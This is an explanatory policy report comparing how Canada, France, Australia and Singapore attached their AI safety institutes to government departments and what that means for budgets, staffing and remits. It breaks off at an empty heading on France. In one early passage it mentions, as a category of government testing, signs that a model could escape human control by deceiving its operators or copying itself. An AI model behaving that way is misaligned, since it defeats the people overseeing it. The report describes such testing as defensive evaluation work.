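# Where Canada, France, Australia and Singapore placed their AI safety institutes, and what each placement means for the institute's remit

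## What is an AI safety institute, and what does a parent department control?

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced AI systems for risks and advises government on them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Canada, France, Australia and Singapore followed between 2024 and 2026. Each of the four attached its institute to an existing government department, agency or secretariat, which is the institute's parent body. Canada and Australia chose departments for industry and innovation. France gave joint control to a defence and security secretariat and an enterprise directorate. Singapore chose a university centre that the country's digital regulator funds.

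A parent body usually decides who defends the institute in parliament, how much it can spend and whom it can hire. It may also shape the institute's remit, meaning its tasks and what it may not do, but how far it does so has to be established from evidence. The four countries are useful to compare because they joined the same international project and then set up their institutes quite differently.

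### Testing without the power to stop a release

Most of an AI safety institute's work is evaluation, which means structured testing of a model or system for capabilities, weaknesses or harmful behaviour. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for its institute, lists four groups of early tests. Testers would check whether a model helps people commit cybercrime or make chemical and biological weapons, and whether it harms society through bias or manipulation. They would also try to break its safeguards and look for signs that it could escape human control, for example by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

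*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their core work was evaluation, alongside research, helping to write standards, and working with other governments and industry. Some of this work was still only planned. By October 2024 only the UK institute had published significant evaluation work, and Japan's had ruled out doing its own research and development.

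The UK government wrote that its institute would not label any system "safe" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. An institute with these limits that finds a dangerous capability can warn ministers, the developer and other governments, but someone else has to act. Araujo and colleagues see an advantage in this, since regulators carry procedural duties and attract political fights that a small expert body can avoid. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), however, argues that testing tools offer only partial protection if the institution behind them has no authority to act on the findings. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, enforces the EU's AI Act as well as evaluating models. The think tank CFG argues in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* that the office is not really an AI safety institute.

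### From Bletchley to the International Network

In 2023, most testing of the most advanced AI models took place inside the companies that built them, and governments could not verify the results. That April, the UK government announced a taskforce to build its own expertise. It later renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

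On 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union, including Australia, Canada, France and Singapore, met developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to the chair's summary, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments planned to invest in public testing capacity, "depending on their circumstances". The UK turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute the same day. The US Department of Commerce announced an American institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023).

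The same ten countries and the EU met again in Seoul in May 2024. Their *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) sets out a shared ambition to build a network and praises the creation of "public and/or government-backed institutions, including AI Safety Institutes". The accompanying Seoul Declaration, also published by the UK government, is broader still and covers research programmes and supervisory bodies. Countries therefore did not have to copy the British model and could use a funding office or a university centre instead.

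The network began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Kenya had joined, but Germany and Italy had not, although both had signed in Seoul. Members did not need to have an institute. The founding statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) refers to institutes "and government mandated offices", and Australia was a founding member a year before it announced an institute. The members set four priorities: research on risks and capabilities, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting the results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

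In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "AI safety" from the group's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the same ten members and the UK as coordinator. The stated aim also changed. In 2024 the members wanted a common technical understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations". The UK government's announcement of the new name, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, does not contain the word "risk". Its stated aim is for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. The government expects this to build public trust, which it ties to AI adoption, jobs and business growth.

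The network's purpose changed less than its new name suggests. Testing had been a priority from the start, and the 2024 statement was also positive about innovation. But the headline purpose no longer includes mitigation, which means making systems safer once a test has found a problem. The network's first best-practice guidance fits this narrower aim. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance helps outside evaluators choose benchmarks, make their results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities.

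### Four ways to attach an institute to government

According to the blog hey.paris, Australia's institute is a branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the Minister for Industry and Innovation, Tim Ayres, announced it on 25 November 2025. Canada's institute is an office that funds outside researchers. It sits within Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, and its research runs through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) and the National Research Council, according to the department's *Question Period Note* (2025). France put existing agencies under the joint steering of the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which serves the Prime Minister, and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise. Singapore designated a university centre, the Digital Trust Centre, as its institute. The Infocomm Media Development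 Authority, an agency that both develops and regulates the digital and media sectors, funds the centre.

CFG expected new bodies to be quick and flexible, and repurposed ones to have established processes and expertise but more bureaucracy. The British taskforce published its first progress report 81 days after its founding, whereas the EU AI Office, which grew out of existing structures, still had no head for its safety unit after 104 days. But Singapore also repurposed an existing organisation, and according to CFG it had already red-teamed a frontier model, or attacked it to find its weaknesses. With so few cases, whether an institute is new or repurposed is a poor guide to how fast it will work.

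### What a parent body can control

A parent body can influence six things: the institute's budget, its hiring and security clearances, its choice of topics, its publications, its access to other agencies, and which minister answers for it.

An institute inside a department has a minister who must account for it. On the day the British institute launched, the technology secretary wrote to the chair of a House of Lords committee about the change (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). In Canada, officials prepare suggested answers about the institute for Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. Ministers can also reorganise the institutes they create. No act of parliament established the UK institute, and the Prime Minister moved it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The formal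 parent may also share control with others. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the American body.

Budgets differ in who can cut them, and when. The UK government promised its institute the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that much. (Araujo and colleagues shorten this to "£100 million until 2030", but £100 million was the initial investment in the taskforce.) The American institute got $10 million for 2024–25 through NIST, whose funding Congress decides each year. Canada committed C$50 million over five years. Fixing a sum for several years gives an institute some protection from political change, though a parent that can review the need for it, as in Britain, keeps some control.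 Institutes also need computing power for large evaluations, and the UK government gave its institute priority access to the national AI computing resource.

Hiring largely determines whether an institute can do technical work. The British and American institutes recruited well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, and the UK planned to borrow staff from companies and civil society. A parent can also fill the top job from its own ranks. The head of NIST became acting director of the American centre when its director resigned in July 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Security clearance limits what staff can do once hired. The UK government argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. Even an excellent researcher can contribute little to those tests without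 clearance. The parent may not control the vetting, which the UK's 2026 reorganisation gives to a separate agency for operational services.

A parent department can change an institute's topics outright or control only some of them. The UK's 2023 plan listed bias and other effects on society alongside weapons and cyberattacks. In February 2025 the department renamed the body the AI Security Institute and stressed risks with security implications, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* classes this as a political decision rather than a technical one. Canada's government keeps only part of the choice, directing one stream of projects while researchers lead another.

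Publication is harder to judge from outside. The UK government promised that its institute would share findings "as appropriate", which leaves wide discretion. There are good reasons for some secrecy. In an article for the network, the Canadian institute argued for maximum transparency but would withhold details that could help someone misuse chemical, biological or nuclear knowledge, or get past a model's safeguards. A department that wants to avoid embarrassment can give the same reason, so outsiders cannot tell from a gap in the published record what caused it. The American centre has such a gap. It had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

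Access to other agencies gives an institute knowledge that it cannot hire or buy. The British institute works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on frontier risks and with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Araujo and colleagues think that government status has probably helped institutes see sensitive information from other agencies and bargain with AI companies, which may fear tougher rules if they refuse to cooperate. Both points are plausible inferences. A parent department cannot simply give an institute access to companies' models. In 2023 the UK government could say only that it would seek the priority access for the institute that companies had already pledged to the taskforce.

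### Why the parent's purpose does not settle the remit

A parent department's purpose does not necessarily determine its institute's remit, so an institute need not be growth-minded because it sits in an industry department, or secretive because it sits in a security secretariat. When the British taskforce became an institute, the technology department kept two of the taskforce's jobs, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's AI capabilities. The institute took the safety research and the evaluations. It therefore had no direct part in spreading AI, even though its parent department had a strong interest in doing so.

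Documents sometimes link an institute's work to its parent body. The US Department of Commerce said that its institute would build on NIST's long history of developing standards, and it put standards for safety, security and testing first on the institute's list of tasks. Even this link is weak, because Araujo and colleagues found work on standards in all three early institutes. Having NIST as a parent may explain why standards came first on the American list, but it cannot explain why they were included at all.

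Official wording is even weaker evidence. Canadian officials write that public trust is essential for AI adoption and innovation, as an innovation department might, but the UK government said much the same on behalf of the whole network, whose members have very different parent departments. A founding document that gives the parent's purpose as the reason for a task would be stronger evidence, as would a change of tasks that followed a change of parent. Comparing Canada and Australia offers another check, because their parent departments have similar purposes but their institutes take different forms.

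## Why did Canada put its institute in the innovation department?

The Canadian government has explained more than once why it wanted an AI safety institute, but not why it put the institute in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). Ministers said they expected safety work to make Canadians more ready to use AI, which is a reason an innovation department would give. ISED probably also got the institute because it already handled much of federal AI policy, but this is an inference.

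### From a budget line to a launch

At the Bletchley Park summit, François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, signalled that he was interested in a Canadian institute, according to Hemmadi's *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (2024). The government set aside C$50 million over five years for the institute in its April 2024 budget.

The institute's share of Canada's C$2.4 billion AI package was about 2%. A June 2026 briefing note by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists the rest. C$2 billion went to computing power for researchers and companies, C$200 million to regional agencies that back AI start-ups and speed up adoption, and C$100 million to helping smaller businesses build and deploy AI. Another C$50 million, over four years, was for workers whose jobs AI affects. The institute and the help for workers were the only items whose main purpose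 was not to get more AI built or used.

Champagne launched the institute in Montréal on 12 November 2024. The government's announcement, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), mentions the misuse of AI for disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference. A security agency could have claimed all three subjects, but Champagne's case for the institute was mostly about trust. Hemmadi quotes him as saying that users "need to feel that this new technology is safe and secure", and reports the reasoning that the institute would help build trust, which would encourage adoption and in turn raise productivity.

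The announcement names Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) as the institute's home in a list of quick facts, but gives no reason for the choice. A later ministerial briefing note does not explain it either, even though it prepares the minister to answer why the government created the institute. ISED's suggested answer covers the speed of AI progress, the need to understand risks and the importance of public trust.

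ISED was probably just the default choice. Its minister had represented Canada on AI safety since the Bletchley summit. CIFAR, a research charity supported by governments and private donors, already ran the national AI strategy with federal money, so a channel for research grants existed. The government also presented the institute as one of several measures, alongside a voluntary code for generative AI developers and the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. A new body in another department would have had to work with all of these from outside ISED.

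The bill never became law. It was stuck in a parliamentary committee when the institute opened and had not passed when the 2025 election was called, as the Canadian Press reported in iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. Ministers had planned the institute as the scientific companion to a law on "high-impact" AI systems, but it has had to work without one.

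### Does testing make people use AI?

Greater trust in AI could plausibly lead more businesses to adopt it. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems. Only about 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. The government treats low trust and low literacy as the main barriers to adoption.

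Distrust and low use of AI occur together in these figures, but that is not evidence that a public testing body changes either of them. The link that matters for the institute is the one between testing and trust. Cost, a lack of skills and doubts about usefulness could also keep a small firm from buying AI.

The placement also creates a risk of conflict, though none is known to have happened. If the institute found a serious fault in a popular model, that would be a success for a safety body, and the finding should be published. But it would be awkward, at least in the short run, for a department that wants more businesses to use AI. The two aims seem to agree over time, because people will trust an institute only if it publishes bad news, but this depends on the department being patient.

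The aim of building trust in AI came from the researchers as well as the department. In Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist who helps lead the CIFAR programme, describes its research as a way to foster trust in AI and teach people to use it responsibly. He also wants the public to have an appropriate perception of what AI can do, which could mean trusting some systems less and others more.

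### An office in ISED, with the research elsewhere

The institute's office in ISED coordinates policy, oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners. CIFAR runs the researcher-led stream, and the National Research Council, the federal government's research organisation, runs the government-directed one.

More than half of the founding money, C$27 million, went to CIFAR (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). That leaves C$23 million over five years for the ISED office and the National Research Council together. CIFAR's money pays for projects that bring together computer and social scientists, and subsidises staff scientists at Canada's three national AI institutes: Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton.

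In the CIFAR stream, researchers propose the projects and a Research Council guides the programme. The council includes researchers and representatives of CIFAR, the National Research Council and the three AI institutes, with three more seats for members at large. According to Brooks, the initial guide to priorities was the international scientific report on AI safety led by the Montréal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That starting point suggests the innovation department was not trying to steer this research towards commercial uses.

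Ministers and officials have more say over the National Research Council's projects. At the launch, the government said the projects would address its own priorities, such as cybersecurity, or involve other countries' institutes. The council's president, Mitch Davies, spoke of AI systems that are "crucial to government priorities and Canada's innovation objectives". His remark comes close to giving the parent department's purpose as a reason for the work, but it is one phrase in a press release, and it describes the AI systems to be made safe rather than the tests to run on them.

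The ISED office has some influence over both streams because it oversees the research agenda. The Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, an outside body attached to the government's Advisory Council on AI, advises the institute on its research priorities. It is not public whether, or how often, the office has overruled researchers or advisers.

When the institute launched, its mandate included testing models, but a senior official told Hemmadi that the government had not decided which risks to test for or whether to seek access to systems before their release. The government had already decided who would receive research money.

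### What the institute has produced

CIFAR made the first awards in June 2025. It gave ten Catalyst projects C$100,000 each for one year to pursue risky ideas that could have large benefits, as Brooks reported in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (2025). The subjects included misinformation, keeping AI models in line with human values, and safety in real-world use. Bengio leads a project that looks for the hidden reasons behind large language models' decisions, according to *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025), a Canadian Press story in CKPG Today.

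In November 2025 CIFAR added two Solution Networks, which are larger teams that work together for longer. One studies what happens when AI-generated material enters the justice system as if it were genuine. The other works on dialect bias, where models tend to work less well for speakers of minority varieties of a language. Both concern harms that people already face rather than the risk of the most advanced models escaping control.

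A partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute addresses that kind of risk more directly. In July 2025 the two institutes agreed on C$1 million for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The following February, CIFAR committed C$1 million, apparently the same money, to the AI Alignment Project (CIFAR, 2026). Each selected project receives C$165,000 for a year, with computing resources and a possible second year. These awards raised the programme's total from twelve projects to sixteen. In March 2026 CIFAR gave more than C$1 million to eight projects on questions that involve both technology and society, as Davidson reported in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (2026).

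Excluding the Solution Networks, these awards total a little over C$3 million. Even if all of it came from CIFAR's C$27 million, that would be a small share. The staff scientists at the three AI institutes will have used some of the rest.

The National Research Council had begun 13 projects by about the end of 2025. The examples from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada are deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks and evaluations for AI models. They don't include cybersecurity, which the government gave as an example at the launch, though the list may be incomplete. The department's June 2026 note describes this stream but doesn't update the count.

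The council has also been setting up a testing laboratory. The NRC advertised for a mid-career researcher to "establish and lead" an AI Safety Lab with the institute's money, in an undated job posting titled *AI Safety Lab Lead (RCO)*. The lab would evaluate advanced systems and turn the results into tools and guidance. Since the NRC still needed someone to found the lab, Canada's own evaluation capacity was evidently new when the post appeared.

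Before that, the institute did contribute to joint tests, led by Singapore and the UK, of models in several languages. Canada covered Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. The institute also jointly published test results and an inventory of risk assessment tools at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. With Australia, it leads the International Network's research on AI-generated content, and the network published a research agenda on it in July 2025. A memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models, and a renewed partnership with the UK in October 2026 have since widened its range of partners.

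The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute published its first blog post on 8 July 2026, about twenty months after the launch. The post recommends what evaluators should report so that others can understand and use their results.

### What "AI for All" added

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a new national strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. The government promises in it C$50 million to expand the institute's ability to track emerging risks, advance technical research and "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models". The institute already did some of each, so the strategy mostly enlarges its existing remit.

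It is not entirely clear what the government means by "transparent evaluations". In the strategy, the phrase suggests that the institute will be open about how it tests models and what it finds. The briefing note that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada prepared that month instead uses "transparency evaluations", which would more naturally mean checking how open a developer is about its model. The note's wording may be a drafting slip, but the difference matters because a commitment to publish test results would limit the department's discretion in a way that a plan to assess companies' openness would not.

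It is also uncertain how long the new money will last. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, told MPs that the government was "doubling the budget" of the institute, in the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026). The total has doubled, from C$50 million to C$100 million. The founding sum averages C$10 million a year. If the new sum also runs for five years, the average would double to C$20 million while the two overlap. But neither the strategy's promise nor the briefing note gives a period for the new sum. The closest indication is a general statement in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) that the strategy will bring in laws, investments and programmes "over the next five years".

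It is unclear whether Budget 2026 changed the institute's funding. In the overview of *Chapter 5* (2026), the budget chapter on safety and sovereignty, the Government of Canada says it is advancing the safe and responsible use of AI. The new measures it highlights there concern defence, online safety and disaster preparedness, and do not include the institute. This is weak evidence that the funding stayed the same, because a highlights list can omit small sums.

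The institute's funding is part of a national strategy whose main measurable goals are economic. The government wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from 12% to 60% by 2034, and expects adoption to help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031. The strategy has no comparable target for safety, such as a number of models to test each year. In the chapter on protecting Canadians, the government calls trust "the foundation that makes broad, confident adoption possible", which is the argument Champagne made in 2024.

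Other spending follows the same priority. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reports C$130 million for commercialising AI research, more than two and a half times the new money for the institute. The government also plans a Canada Trusted AI Certification programme to help people recognise trustworthy products, but the strategy lists it separately from the institute's work. If the institute did end up certifying products, its job would be quite different from that of the British institute, whose government decided at the start not to label systems "safe".

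### Critics of the strategy, and the minister's reply

Some of the criticism came before the strategy. In June 2025 the Canadian Press noted that governments were turning from AI safety towards adoption. Catherine Régis, a law professor who helps lead the CIFAR programme, said the change worried her, though she thought Canada could use its research strength as soft power. At a February 2026 hearing, an opposition MP read out a statement in which 160 academics, lawyers and civil society organisations objected that the public consultation on the strategy put business and economic interests first (Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026). Solomon replied that more than 11,000 submissions and a task force of 28 experts had informed the work.

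After the launch, critics focused on the lack of rules for AI. A Globe and Mail report, reposted as CFA's *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026), found no new regulatory measures in the strategy beyond privacy and online harms bills the government had long promised. Avi Lewis, leader of the New Democratic Party, called the strategy "heavy on hype". Vass Bednar, who runs a public policy institute, said it was "mostly interested in adoption, and then worrying about the tough stuff later".

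Helen Hayes of Simon Fraser University made a more precise objection. She agreed that Canadians distrust AI, but argued that the government was treating distrust as a lack of literacy. People can learn how AI works without knowing whether a company has tested its system for harm or whether anyone oversees it. If they distrust AI for good reasons, the government has to address those reasons to increase trust and adoption, and an institute that tests models does this better than a training course. The government funds both, so her criticism is strongest as a complaint about the balance between them.

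When Solomon appeared before the industry committee on 15 June 2026, Raquel Dancho, a Conservative MP, pointed out that the institute would get only about 2% of the strategy's C$2.3 billion. Its share of the 2024 package was almost the same. The percentage is an imperfect measure of priority, because subsidising computing power costs far more than paying researchers. Dancho's larger point was that the institute does not defend the country against cyberattacks and that the strategy had no dedicated funding for that work. Solomon answered that the money for cyber-defence was in a separate defence industrial strategy.

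Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc Québécois told Minister Solomon that the plan contained "nothing" on oversight, and asked whether a bill like the failed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would follow. Solomon first listed the strategy's targets for jobs, adoption and literacy. When pressed, he pointed to two new bills, one on social media and AI chatbots and one on privacy, which a planned digital safety commission would enforce. He also repeatedly mentioned the institute's larger budget.

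Solomon's reply answers part of the criticism. As he described them, the bills would put legal duties on companies to protect children and personal information, so it is too strong to say the government offered no oversight. They do not replace the law that ministers had planned to accompany the institute in 2024, and Solomon did not say the government would bring back such a law. Bengio, who has pressed governments to take the risks of AI seriously, still welcomed the strategy for advocating AI that is "safe, ethical, trustworthy".

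### A minister for both adoption and safety

The institute stayed in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) when responsibility for it passed from Champagne, then innovation minister, to Solomon, the first person to hold the AI portfolio. Solomon calls ISED "my department", and Mark Schaan, an ISED associate deputy minister, accompanies him to parliamentary hearings. ISED's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) gives an ISED address for his press secretary. Solomon is also responsible for the federal agency that promotes economic development in southern Ontario.

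One minister therefore has to promote AI adoption, support the companies that build AI and answer for the institute that studies its dangers. Experts told Global News in spring 2026 that in his first year he had put adoption and the growth of the industry ahead of safety risks. Solomon rejects the idea that these priorities compete. He told the industry committee that trust "is what will make adoption possible".

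Solomon has also given the institute work that fits neither research stream. After a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the government learned that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's behaviour on ChatGPT eight months earlier and had not alerted the police. Solomon summoned the company's senior staff to Ottawa and demanded that OpenAI work with the institute to review whether it should have reported other past incidents. In June 2026 he told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the institute was still working on the assessment. The task has little to do with innovation policy, and the institute received it because Solomon needed technical help in a crisis and had its experts available.

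Another task comes from the adoption programme. The government has promised every post-secondary student access to a "trusted" AI agent. When an MP asked who would decide what counts as trusted, Solomon said the choice was still in development and that the government would consult the institute. The institute would then be advising on the safety of a product that its minister had already promised to provide.

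## Why is France's institute steered by both a security secretariat and an enterprise directorate?

The French government wanted its institute both to protect national security and to help AI spread through the economy, and it put one body from each side in charge. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) jointly steer INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. The government stated both aims when it announced the institute on 31 January 2025, but they explain why it wanted an institute more than why two bodies share control of it. The choice of members offers a more practical explanation, because one of INESIA's four members reports to the SGDSN and another works from the economy ministry.

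### One body for the Prime Minister, one for business

The SGDSN assists the Prime Minister on defence and national security (ANSSI, 2023). The secretariat also has operational services. In an opinion on the 2026 budget, the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, lists four: the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the foreign-interference unit Viginum, and two services that deal with classified communications and technical intelligence.

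The SGDSN does a wide range of security work. For the Paris Olympics, by its own account, it oversaw cybersecurity, protected officials' communications, organised crisis management, looked for foreign interference online and extended a scheme for detecting explosives to private security firms. The chapters of its *Rapport d'activité 2023* describe similar work, and one covers support for the intelligence services. No chapter has AI in its title, so testing AI models was probably a fairly new job for the secretariat when it took on INESIA.

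The DGE is part of the economy ministry, answers to its minister, and exists to help French companies grow. Its work on AI has mostly been to encourage them to adopt the technology. The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, gives two examples in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). Early in 2025 the directorate asked organisations to share their experience of adopting AI and got nearly 600 replies. It was also preparing an "AI observatory", a map of problems that companies had already solved with AI, in the hope that their competitors would copy them.

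The two bodies therefore have different ministers and different concerns about an AI model. A security secretariat is concerned with what an attacker could do with it, and an enterprise directorate with whether a company can rely on it. While one minister in Canada has to weigh adoption against safety, in France two parts of the government could disagree about that balance, and the Prime Minister would be the natural person to settle it.

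The economy ministry and the security side had already quarrelled over cybersecurity. In an opinion piece, Daviot (2022) complained that Bruno Le Maire, then the economy minister, had made a €700 million "takeover bid" for cybersecurity. By this account, Le Maire and the DGE prepared a national strategy without consulting others and concentrated on its industrial side. Daviot thought such decisions belonged in the defence and national security council, where they bind everyone. This is one critic's version, but joint steering could prevent this sort of dispute.

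### From a proposed authority to a shared institute

A year before INESIA existed, the think tank Institut Montaigne called for a stronger body. Its paper *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (Milo Rignell, 2024) argued that France had fallen behind the countries that announced AI safety institutes in late 2023, even though it was about to host the next big AI summit. Institut Montaigne had made similar recommendations in April 2023.

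Rignell proposed starting in 2024 with an evaluation centre that would bring existing organisations together. The centre would develop into a French AI authority, which parliament would create by law. The authority would rigorously test the performance and risks of the most advanced AI, and help AI companies manage their risks and comply with the EU's AI Act.

Institut Montaigne argued that evaluation is useful however strictly a country regulates AI. Where there are few rules, testing is a minimum safety net, because the authorities can step in if they judge a risk unacceptable. Testing can also help a government update its rules as the technology changes.

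The government announced INESIA ten days before the Paris AI Action Summit opened. According to the economy ministry, as relayed in Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), France needed tools to guarantee the security of AI "in order to support its development". The ministry mentioned medicine, education, industry and information as sensitive sectors where AI use needed a framework. The government also promised to guarantee national security in the field.

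The ministry describes security work as serving economic development. This is clearer evidence of a parent body's influence than anything in the Canadian launch documents, because the ministry gives an economic purpose as the reason for a task. That purpose fits the DGE's role well, and the promise about national security fits the SGDSN's equally well, so neither body looks like a late addition to the other's project.

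Diplomacy probably affected the timing. France had joined the International Network in November 2024 without an institute, and the government said INESIA would let it "play a full role" there. It also gave France an institute to present at the summit it was hosting days later. In the government's AI plan, *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), the Prime Minister presented INESIA as a way to create trust and as "une première en Europe". That description could be right only for the European Union, because the British institute was more than a year older.

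INESIA looks much like the centre Rignell had proposed. It brings together existing organisations, and its main job is evaluation. But Rignell's centre was supposed to lead to an authority with a basis in law, and INESIA has remained a grouping. In December 2026, ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* still described it as researchers and engineers from four organisations. Rignell also wanted the authority to help companies comply with regulation, whereas INESIA's task is mainly to help the regulator.

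The government may not have taken the idea from Institut Montaigne. In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), Fabien Le Voyer, who directs the research institute's AI programme, said that Inria had worked on AI evaluation with the other three members for more than a year. Its agreements with each of them went back even further. Officials could have arrived at the same design by giving this cooperation a name and a common strategy.

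### What the four members bring

ANSSI brings knowledge of how attackers get into computer systems, which testers need to judge whether a model would make an attack easier. It is also the member closest to the centre of government, since the Prime Minister appoints its director general by decree.

Inria, the national research institute for computer science, contributes scientists and university connections. It has coordinated the research side of France's AI strategy since 2018. Karteek Alahari, its deputy scientific director for AI, said in an Inria interview that a public research institute is a neutral actor that can work with everyone on the security of AI models.

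The LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing, has the longest record of testing AI. When INESIA began, the laboratory had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations over more than 15 years, according to LNE (2025). These covered language-processing systems, image-processing systems and robots. Much of this experience must come from narrower systems than today's general-purpose models, because the laboratory started more than a decade before ChatGPT. But the skill of designing fair and repeatable tests also applies to the newer models.

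PEReN is a government centre of expertise that gives digital regulators technical support. It works with RegalIA, an Inria project that studies from the outside how platforms such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers. That experience is also useful for AI models, because regulators often have to judge systems whose inner workings companies do not share.

INESIA's membership helps explain its joint steering. ANSSI reports to the SGDSN, and PEReN works from Bercy, the economy ministry's headquarters. If the DGE had led INESIA alone, a business directorate would have directed the work of a national security agency. Putting the SGDSN in sole charge would have given a defence body the lead on reliability and market regulation, which the economy ministry regards as its own work. Sharing control meant the government didn't have to move any of the four members. No official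 has given this as the reason, but it requires fewer assumptions than supposing that the government acted on a considered theory of how AI testing should be run.

### No legal personality, and borrowed staff and money

The launch of INESIA created no new entity, and Le Voyer told Inria's interviewer that the institute "does not have legal personality". It therefore cannot sign contracts, employ anyone or own equipment. One of its members or the State has to do these things for it.

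INESIA's lack of legal personality would not by itself rule out a staff and a budget. A branch of a ministry has no legal personality either, but it may have its own posts and budget line. INESIA is a looser arrangement because its experts come from its four members. ANSSI, Inria and LNE give no headcount or annual budget in their descriptions of the institute.

The traceable funding goes through INESIA's members. LNE describes INESIA as "supported by France2030", the national investment plan, but gives no amount. In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, also under France 2030, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). This is very likely the programme Le Voyer listed among INESIA's missions in early 2025. Inria runs it as part of its job of organising national digital technology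 research, so the funds belong to a research programme and INESIA cannot spend them as it likes.

ANSSI is funded through the SGDSN, and the Sénat's opinion shows how tight that funding can be. The government released €18 million that it had frozen and added €12.4 million for the secretariat's priority services, partly to strengthen technical intelligence and classified communications. ANSSI's director general told the senators that the extra funds had also paid for infrastructure projects that would otherwise have been postponed.

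This makes it hard to say what France spends on its institute, whereas Canada set a sum for its own. A French MP who wanted to ask whether INESIA has enough money would first need to work out how much of each member organisation's spending counts as the institute's.

### The three missions of 2025

LNE lists three missions from the launch: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation.

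The focus on reliability and performance comes mainly from the economic side. A company choosing between models wants to know which one works, and Le Voyer expected the institute to compare systems and create new tests where none existed, for example in French. Inria was preparing a public ranking of models on French-language tasks with partners including LNE and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. One test used questions from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam. A ranking like this helps buyers and may help French developers if their models do better in French than in English.

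The second mission, securing advanced models, belongs more to the SGDSN. It is the closest of the three to what the British institute does.

INESIA's support for regulation draws on both its security and enterprise sides. Le Voyer told Inria's interviewer that INESIA differed from other institutes because it works under the AI Act and does not deal only with security. Its methods would cover every kind of system the act regulates, including older and simpler ones, and would help check legal requirements on reliability, robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. The institute's work could then cover a program that sorts job applications as much as a frontier model. This work suits PEReN and LNE, though the cybersecurity requirement also involves the security side. INESIA helps regulators but does not enforce the act.

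On paper, then, the economic side had at least as large a share of the work as the security side. The word *sécurité* in INESIA's name can mean protection from attack or, more broadly, safety, so the name doesn't show which side carries more weight either. Rignell had used a different word, *sûreté*, for the institutes abroad.

### By December 2026, security work dominated

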